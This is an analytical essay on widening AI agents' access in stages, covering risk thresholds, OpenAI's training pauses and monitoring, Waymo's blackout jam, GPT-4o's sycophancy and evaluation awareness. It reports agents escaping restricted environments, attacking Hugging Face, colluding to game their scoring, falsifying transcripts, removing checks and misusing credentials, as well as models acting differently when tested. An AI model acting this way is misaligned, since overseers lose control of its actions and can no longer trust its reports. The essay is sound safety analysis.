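The shop's loss budget is closer to what Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call a *risk threshold*, a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because a capability is only a proxy for harm. But risk thresholds are harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable and companies may be tempted to produce low estimates to stay under a fixed limit. They advise choosing a risk threshold first, using it to help set capability thresholds,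 and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Some industries do publish such limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through test flights alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or 10,000 aircraft flying continuously for 34 years. Showing that an aircraft meets the limit therefore also requires calculations of how its parts fail. Developers have no comparably reliable way to calculate how an AI model will fail, so adopting aviation's limit would not give them the same level of assurance.

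### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available but restrict its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. A small group of testers would get those abilities first, and people doing defensive work would then get them through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Similarly, a shop could let its agent serve every customer but keep the cap low for most of them.

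The company published several test results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Share of disallowed cyber requests refused, when people tried to get round the safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Share of tests in which the model tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task | 56% | 0% |

These are large improvements, but at a refusal rate of 91.5%, 8.5% of the requests still get through. If a person made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. OpenAI has other protections, including software that checks for misuse, so the real chance of getting help with an attack should be lower. The zero in the second row is hard to interpret without the number of tests.

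OpenAI also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI cautions that models may recognise when they are being tested. Even without that problem, showing that Astra behaves better than Sol doesn't establish that it behaves well enough.

*Path to Astra* doesn't state what results OpenAI would need to see from the first testers before giving more people the advanced tools. Starting with people who want to defend systems is sensible because they are less likely to cause harm, but for the same reason OpenAI can learn little from them about what attackers would do.

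OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first and planned to adjust them later. Loosening safeguards also widens access, even if the number of users stays the same, so developers need evidence for that step too.

### Smaller training runs before the largest one

An agent can cause harm before anyone outside the company has access to it, because it acts during part of its training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, often with tools, and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains why the company paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level.

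After the pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold and did smaller runs first. It wanted to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of *alignment*, meaning that the models act as their developers intend.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated systems look for signs of trouble as the model works and examine the whole sequence of events. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

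Under those rules, an agent could continue for up to an hour after the first sign of trouble. That may be soon enough to stop a plan that takes days, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Fast and irreversible actions need a limit that blocks them in advance.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after adding new safety and security requirements. On 20 September, a research model in training got limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. They succeeded, using misconfigured services and previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet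 that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

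A smaller run works well for revealing behaviour that a model shows often, but it is less likely to reveal a rare gap in the surrounding software, because agents make fewer attempts. OpenAI's later decision to have agents search for gaps deliberately makes more sense than waiting for a small run to reveal them by chance.

### What has to happen before the next stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI keeps models in sealed-off environments during research, tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely during internal deployment, and guards against misuse and misalignment on a larger scale after release. The table shows what came before each step in the cases above.

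| What OpenAI was widening | How it started | What came before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | A demonstration for a few news outlets | Lessons shared at each step, by Brundage's account |
| The long-running model | Limited internal use | A pause, new safeguards and replays of known failures |
| The largest training run | Smaller runs | New safety and security requirements |
| Astra's advanced cyber tools | A small group of testers | No condition stated in *Path to Astra* |
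| Training after 20 September | A halt | Attempted escapes by agents, followed by repairs |

OpenAI's accounts of the long-running model and Astra report test results but give no numeric threshold for widening access. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies generally did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Some may have adopted such limits since.

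OpenAI has come closer to setting numeric conditions for training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes September 2026 guidelines that advise developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested and to set thresholds that would block further training. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI also wants to develop *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, but calls them an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

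A company can hold a model back without publishing a pass mark. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the model's protections. It is also reasonable to keep some judgement in the decision. OpenAI's tests didn't cover the kind of failures the long-running model had, so a pass mark on those tests would not have stopped its release. But without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the company has applied its own standard or lowered it to meet a deadline. Publishing one would help them check, as long as meeting it didn't guarantee approval.

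Independent assessors could also help. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers.

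thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised, which was the same access as employees. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the removals affect its conclusions, so readers should at least learn where evidence is missing.

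### Advice for companies that use agents

Companies that use agents face a smaller version of the same decision. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, advises them to widen an agent's autonomy in stages. First the agent makes suggestions, then it acts with approval, and finally it acts alone within set limits while people handle the exceptions. GitLab says that before each step, the company should decide what success rate the agent must reach "over enough instances".

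GitLab doesn't say how many instances are enough, and the number matters as much as the rate. An agent that succeeds in 19 of 20 cases has a 95% success rate, but its true failure rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. With 950 successes in 1,000 cases, the success rate is the same, but the upper bound on the failure rate drops to about 6%. The shop should therefore write its condition as an upper bound, such as "no more than 0.3% of refunds wrong, at 95% confidence".

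One of GitLab's suggested measures is how often people accept the agent's work. But GitLab also warns that people may fall into approving everything, and says a check that nobody really carries out is worse than none. Careless reviewers would produce a high acceptance rate, which would then justify giving the agent more freedom. The shop can avoid this by having someone else recheck a sample of the approved refunds.

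Once an agent has passed, GitLab would require a reason at each regular review for not widening its autonomy. That seems reasonable for frequent, reversible work, where excessive caution mainly wastes staff time. It is riskier if the next step brings new dangers. For example, a good record on refunds of up to 100 euros doesn't justify a presumption in favour of raising the limit to 500, because larger refunds may attract forgers.

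GitLab illustrates its advice with a company that introduced AI code reviews. The first attempt was noisy and sometimes wrong, and engineers stopped trusting it. The company then tried commercial review tools with a few teams, found that they caught problems people had missed, and expanded their use. Later it let an agent attempt repairs, which a person then checked. The example supports starting with a few teams, but it doesn't show how a numeric condition works in practice, because GitLab gives no success rate for any step.

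Amazon's cloud division recommends "progressive autonomy deployment", in which agents start under mandatory human oversight and the system automatically reduces their autonomy when it detects a security problem. The shop's refund service could lower its cap from 100 euros to 20 when an unusual number of claims arrive with similar photographs. Customers with small claims would still get their money quickly, whereas a complete stop would send everyone to a clerk.

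Neither approach shows how much testing is enough. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, find no widely accepted standard. Teams use their own judgement to choose acceptable failure rates, unusual cases and samples of the agent's work, which makes projects hard to compare.

They recommend testing an agent's *trajectory*, the recorded sequence of its reasoning, tool use and observations, because many failures don't appear in the final result. For instance, the shop's agent might pay the right refund after reading fifty other customers' files, and a success rate based only on refund amounts would count that as a success. OpenAI's move from monitoring single actions to monitoring whole sequences addresses the same weakness, so the shop should include the agent's steps in its definition of a mistake.

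### Whether gradual release experiments on the public

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, told Nolan that gradual release may expose people to harmful behaviour before developers have fully dealt with it. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public", and said no other industry would be allowed to do it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw gradual release as an excuse for releasing systems without first testing them properly in isolation.

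OpenAI replies, in its account of the long-running model, that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. If some failures appear only in real use, it is better for them to appear while few people have access and someone is watching. The July case supports this, since limited use revealed failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. However, this argument justifies limited release only after thorough testing.

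Iterative deployment also works less well when each new model differs greatly from the last. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that it best suits frequent releases with minor changes, and he doubted that OpenAI's models would always fit that description. After a large jump in ability, the previous model's record is a poor guide, so the first stage for the new model has to be small again.

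Chaudhry's comparison with other industries goes too far, because doctors in early cancer trials also give patients drugs whose safe dose nobody yet knows. But those patients have agreed to take part, and the doctors set rules in advance for lowering the dose. The contestants on GitHub and the staff of Hugging Face had not agreed to join an experiment. The objection is stronger for bystanders than for users, who can at least decide whether to accept the risk.

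A developer can protect bystanders by cutting the agent off from the outside world during the first stage. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November post, says that the company has disconnected the training of its most advanced models from the live internet. OpenAI has also built a central control that can halt research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Once a model moves to internal use, employees can give it access to the wider internet, the company's chat and its code, which it needs to do useful work. Bystanders' safety then depends on the model's own behaviour, the limits on its actions and how quickly someone notices a problem.

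## Why results at small scale may not hold at large scale

OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved while few people had access to it, which is the best time to discover a problem. Other systems have worked well on a small scale and then failed on a large one. Sometimes this happens because the small sample missed a rare kind of case. But a system can also fail because something else changes as its use grows, and then even a very long trial at the original size may not reveal the problem.

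### Shared resources run out

Waymo runs driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but if the software is uncertain, a car may request confirmation from a remote worker before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the requests piled up. Some cars waited at junctions and made the traffic jams worse.

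Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, called the incident an "operational management failure" and told Fortune (2025) that the cars' own software did not seem to have failed.

In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these they drove on by themselves. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

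The company's emergency hotline also became overloaded. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, though it finds the cars' effects hard to separate from those of the power cut.

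Delays like these can grow very suddenly. If requests arrive at random and one person handles them, a standard formula for queues gives:

average time until a decision = 1 / (capacity − requests)

Suppose the shop's clerk can decide 32 large refunds in an eight-hour day.

| Requests a day | Average time until a decision |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.1 working hours |
| 28 | 2 working hours |
| 30 | 4 working hours |
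| 31 | 8 working hours |
| 33 | No limit, because the backlog keeps growing |

Raising the number of requests from 25 to 31, an increase of only 24%, makes the average wait seven times as long. Requests may also arrive together. A power cut makes many cars send help requests on the same afternoon, and a faulty batch of washing machines could bring the shop dozens of large claims in one week.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. In December, such an alert might have shortened the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension, but it only works once a surge has begun.

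The shop could find the problem earlier by shrinking the shared resource along with the trial. If the agent serves 5% of customers, it should get only 5% of the clerks' time. Otherwise the clerks will answer quickly during the trial and fall behind at full scale. This check is slightly too strict, because a large team copes with random peaks better than a small one.

Small incidents can also give a warning. In June 2025, six months before the power cut, San Francisco's dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting effective help. The city now wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them.

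### The metric misses the harm

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, a fault known as *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well in most automated tests and in an *A/B test*, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their responses with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users in the A/B test liked the update.

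A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. If people like flattery, testing more of them only measures their approval more precisely. The harm was presumably already there in the small trial, but the trial didn't measure it.

OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the rewards in training. The A/B test used the same kind of ratings, so flattery could have helped the model in both training and the test. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI's early assessment was that together they might have caused the sycophancy. Small tests of separate changes can therefore miss a fault that appears only when the changes are combined.

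The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from wide use that something was wrong, but the rollout was already complete. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The shop would make a similar mistake if it judged its refund agent by customer ratings. Suppose 1,000 customers ask for refunds and 50 of them are cheating. A careful agent refuses 40 of the cheats, who all leave bad ratings. A careless agent pays everyone. If all the other customers are satisfied, the careful agent scores 96% and the careless one scores 100%.

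The check is to name the likely harms before the trial and measure each separately from users' approval. The shop's staff do this by checking a sample of granted refunds. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. The second change is especially useful for harms nobody thought to measure, because the testers' unease was the only warning OpenAI had before the launch.

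### The surroundings react

An investor who buys a few shares hardly affects their price, but one who buys a great many pushes it up and has to pay more. *Metaorder* is the usual name for all the orders that belong to one trading decision. The *square-root law* estimates how far a metaorder moves the price:

price change = c × σ × √(Q / V)

Here Q is the number of shares in the metaorder, V is the number that all investors trade in a day, σ (sigma) is the share's typical daily price movement, and c is a constant. Splitting the purchase into small orders doesn't avoid the effect, because Q is the total across all of them.

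*The "double" square-root law* (2025), which uses data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, describes the square-root law as arguably one of the most robust regularities found in the last 30 years. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) tested the law on 178 days of trading in Apple shares and found that it fitted much better than simple proportion. That study covers only one company and reconstructs its metaorders from anonymous trades.

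The price change grows with the square root of the order size, Q, but the investor pays it on every share, so the total extra cost is proportional to Q × √Q, or Q^1.5. Doubling the order multiplies the extra cost by 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

Suppose investors trade a million shares a day at 100 euros each, σ is 2% and c is 0.5. For simplicity, the investor pays the full price change on the whole order.

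| Shares bought | Price change | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 euros |
| 20,000 | 0.14% | 2,800 euros |
| 40,000 | 0.20% | 8,000 euros |
| 100,000 | 0.32% | 31,600 euros |

Multiplying the extra cost of a 10,000-share trial by ten would give a prediction of 10,000 euros for 100,000 shares, less than a third of the figure in the table.

A trial with very small orders can be even more misleading. *Co-impact* (2018) found that the law holds fairly well for metaorders of between 0.1% and 10% of a day's trading. Below that range, the paper gets a better, though imperfect, fit by adding a constant to Q / V under the square root. The constant matters most for the smallest orders, so their price change hardly depends on their size. Their total cost would seem to grow roughly in proportion to size, with an exponent close to 1. A trader who measured the exponent only on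 tiny orders would underestimate the cost of large ones.

The law also has an upper limit. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) notes that the law applies to orders that are a small enough share of the market and that investors carry out neither too fast nor too slowly.

People can check whether the surroundings are reacting by comparing the cost per unit at several sizes. A trader would compare the extra cost per share, and the shop would compare the loss per euro refunded. If that figure rises with size, the exponent is above 1.

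Customers may react more slowly than traders, because news of a generous refund agent takes time to spread. After each increase, the shop should hold the cap steady for a while to see whether losses continue to rise.

### Many copies interact

Some of Waymo's stranded cars blocked others. According to a comment from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. This could be difficult for a system that treats each car as independent, and a trial with one car would not reveal the problem.

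AI agents that can communicate may affect one another much more than agents that can't. In July 2026, agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack.

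Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Together they did things that none could have done alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Testing each agent separately could not have shown what the group would do.

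METR's numbers are approximate. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small fraction of the agents' messages and activity.

Even a small risk per agent can become large in a big group. Suppose each isolated agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way to contact the others. With 10 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1%. With 1,200 it is 70%, and a single success may be enough to put them all in contact if the first agent leaves messages that the others can find. Similarly, if the shop's refund agents shared a file of notes, one agent might record which wording persuades the clerk to approve a claim, and every other agent could then use it.

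A useful check is to increase the number of copies in steps and watch for contact that should not happen. If agents are supposed to be isolated, a single message between them is reason enough to stop.

OpenAI later replayed its records of the incident with expanded monitoring in place. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This was an easy test because OpenAI already knew what had happened. The September incident that led OpenAI to halt training again is better evidence, though it is only one case. The monitoring flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

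Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This is another reason for the shop to take its figures from its payment records, which the agent cannot change.

### Good conduct when little is at stake

The agent may behave differently once it has more to gain or knows that nobody is testing it. If so, its good conduct in small matters is weak evidence of how it will act in large ones. Suppose that before its trial, the shop sees an 89% chance that the agent is reliable and makes no mistakes, a 10% chance that it is careless and gets 5% of refunds wrong, and a 1% chance that it handles small refunds perfectly but would misuse its authority over large ones.

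The agent then pays 100 small refunds without a mistake. A careless agent would do this only 0.6% of the time, so the chance that the agent is careless drops from 10% to less than 0.1%. The chance that it would misuse large refunds rises slightly, from 1% to 1.1%, because such an agent would also handle small refunds correctly. The shop cannot rule out this possibility, however many small refunds the agent handles correctly.

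This argument works only if the agent can tell situations that look like tests from other situations and acts differently in the two. The agent doesn't have to be plotting anything, since it may simply have learned to behave this way.

A model can easily tell a small refund from a large one, because the amount is written in the request. Tests are harder to recognise, but models are getting better at it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing, and in each family of closed-source models the newest did best. Because the models were asked to classify the records, these scores don't measure how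 often models think about tests unprompted, or whether this changes what they do.

An OpenAI study from November 2026 looked at behaviour. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the results:

| Measure | In the test | In real use |
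|---|---|---|
| Share of runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test | 57.0% to 83.7% | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| How often the model respected warnings | 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower than in real use | Higher for all six models |

The models behaved worse in the test than in real use, whereas people usually fear the reverse, possibly because the models misjudged what the test was measuring. Runs in which the model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly, and six models are too few for firm conclusions. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that scored better in the test also tended to behave better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models.

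One concern is that models behave better when they know they are being tested, and a smaller experiment found a clear effect of this kind in one of two models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task on which they often cheated, then added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work "very tentative", and these figures come from a single test environment. The models were also told about the test, which is different from working it out for themselves.

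Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than the company's earlier models did, but that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Other findings are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely, but also an experiment in which adding or removing such remarks barely changed the models' answers.

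Counting a model's remarks about being tested may not be enough to detect the problem, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found differences between what six open-weight models represented internally about being tested and what they wrote.

Researchers have observed models recognising tests and, in some cases, behaving better or worse because of it. The fear is that an agent will deliberately build up a good record on small tasks in order to exploit a large one. None of the measurements above shows this happening. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports a similar concern from Anthropic, that a model might underperform on purpose to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

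OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) said the company had no evidence that the models then in use could suddenly "flip a switch" and start scheming in seriously harmful ways. The company also thought those models had little opportunity to do serious harm, but the attack on Hugging Face has made that judgement out of date. The attack does not show that agents had been waiting for a chance to do harm, since METR traced it to their attempts to fool the scoring.

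To check its own agent, the shop could replay the same complaint with different amounts, such as 20, 500 and 2,000 euros, and compare the error rates. It could also have the agent decide large claims without telling it whether a clerk will review the decision before any money moves. If the agent's decisions get worse as the amounts rise, the shop will find out without losing money. If they don't get worse, the result is useful but not conclusive, because the agent may still recognise a replay.

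### Real use, small steps and continued monitoring

One reply to these worries is that a small trial involves real customers and payments, so the agent has no staged test to recognise. This is a clear advantage over simulations. OpenAI has found that a model can recognise even a replay of real work as a test if the simulated tools respond inconsistently. OpenAI also reports that models which did better on tests built from real incidents later behaved more safely in use.

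But real use solves only part of the problem, because the agent can still see that a refund is small. The safeguards that keep a trial's risks acceptable also hide some behaviour, because nobody learns what the agent would have done without them. If a 100-euro cap stops a payment of 2,000 euros, the shop should investigate the attempt and not just count it as a success for the cap.

Raising the cap in small steps also limits the loss when an agent first misuses its authority, though it doesn't prevent the misuse. If the misuse starts at some unknown amount, a shop that doubles its cap each time will first lose at most twice the largest refund it has already tried. Getting from 20 euros to 2,000 this way would take seven doublings, but a shop that went there directly could lose 2,000 euros on the first bad refund.

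Raising the cap in steps works only if the shop keeps monitoring after each increase. Waymo's cars ran for hours without notable trouble before the requests piled up, and OpenAI needed about three days of wide use to recognise the flattery. Some of the shop's problems may take weeks to appear. If the supplier replaces the model behind the agent, the shop should also lower the cap and repeat at least part of the trial.

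### How far one result can raise the limit

The shop can estimate a safe next step from its loss budget and the highest scaling exponent it considers plausible:

new limit = current limit × (bearable loss / possible loss at the current limit)^(1/k)

After 1,000 refunds capped at 20 euros each, with no errors found, the shop could still be losing 600 euros a month, which is less than the 5,000 it can bear.

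| Scaling exponent k | New limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 167 euros |
| 1.5 | 82 euros |
| 2 | 58 euros |
| 3 | 41 euros |

With k at 1, the formula gives the same 167 euros the shop calculated earlier from its loss budget. If losses could grow with the cube of the cap, the same clean trial supports a cap of only about 41 euros. Until the shop has measured k, doubling the cap is reasonable, but raising it eightfold is risky. After each step, the shop can put its latest results into the formula. The steps become smaller as the possible loss approaches the budget, and stop when the loss equals it.

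The formula does not protect against sudden jumps, such as when a clerk's queue exceeds its capacity or a group of agents discovers how to communicate. The shop needs separate checks for these, even when the step in euros is small.

### Actions with no small version

Some actions cannot be tried on a small scale first. An agent can email 30 customers before it emails 30,000, or correct ten records before it corrects 10,000. But publishing a password exposes it completely, and deleting a tenth of the only copy of a file doesn't show whether the rest is still needed. At PocketOS, the agent had only one volume to delete, and deleting it removed everything.

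Rehearsing on a copy shows whether a command works, but not whether the agent will choose the right target when it works on the real system.

OpenAI acknowledges that some failures are too serious to risk in live use. To find them in advance, it gives large amounts of computing power to *auditor agents*, which look for ways to make a model misbehave. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones. A search like this can prove that a failure is possible, but if it finds nothing, the rule of three doesn't apply, because the auditors' attempts are not a random sample of real use.

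It may be possible to change the action so that it has a small version. Railway's 48-hour recovery period, for example, lets people reverse a deletion that would otherwise be permanent, and a company can learn from the deletions they reverse. If the action can't be changed this way, the agent can list what to delete, but a person has to give the final command.
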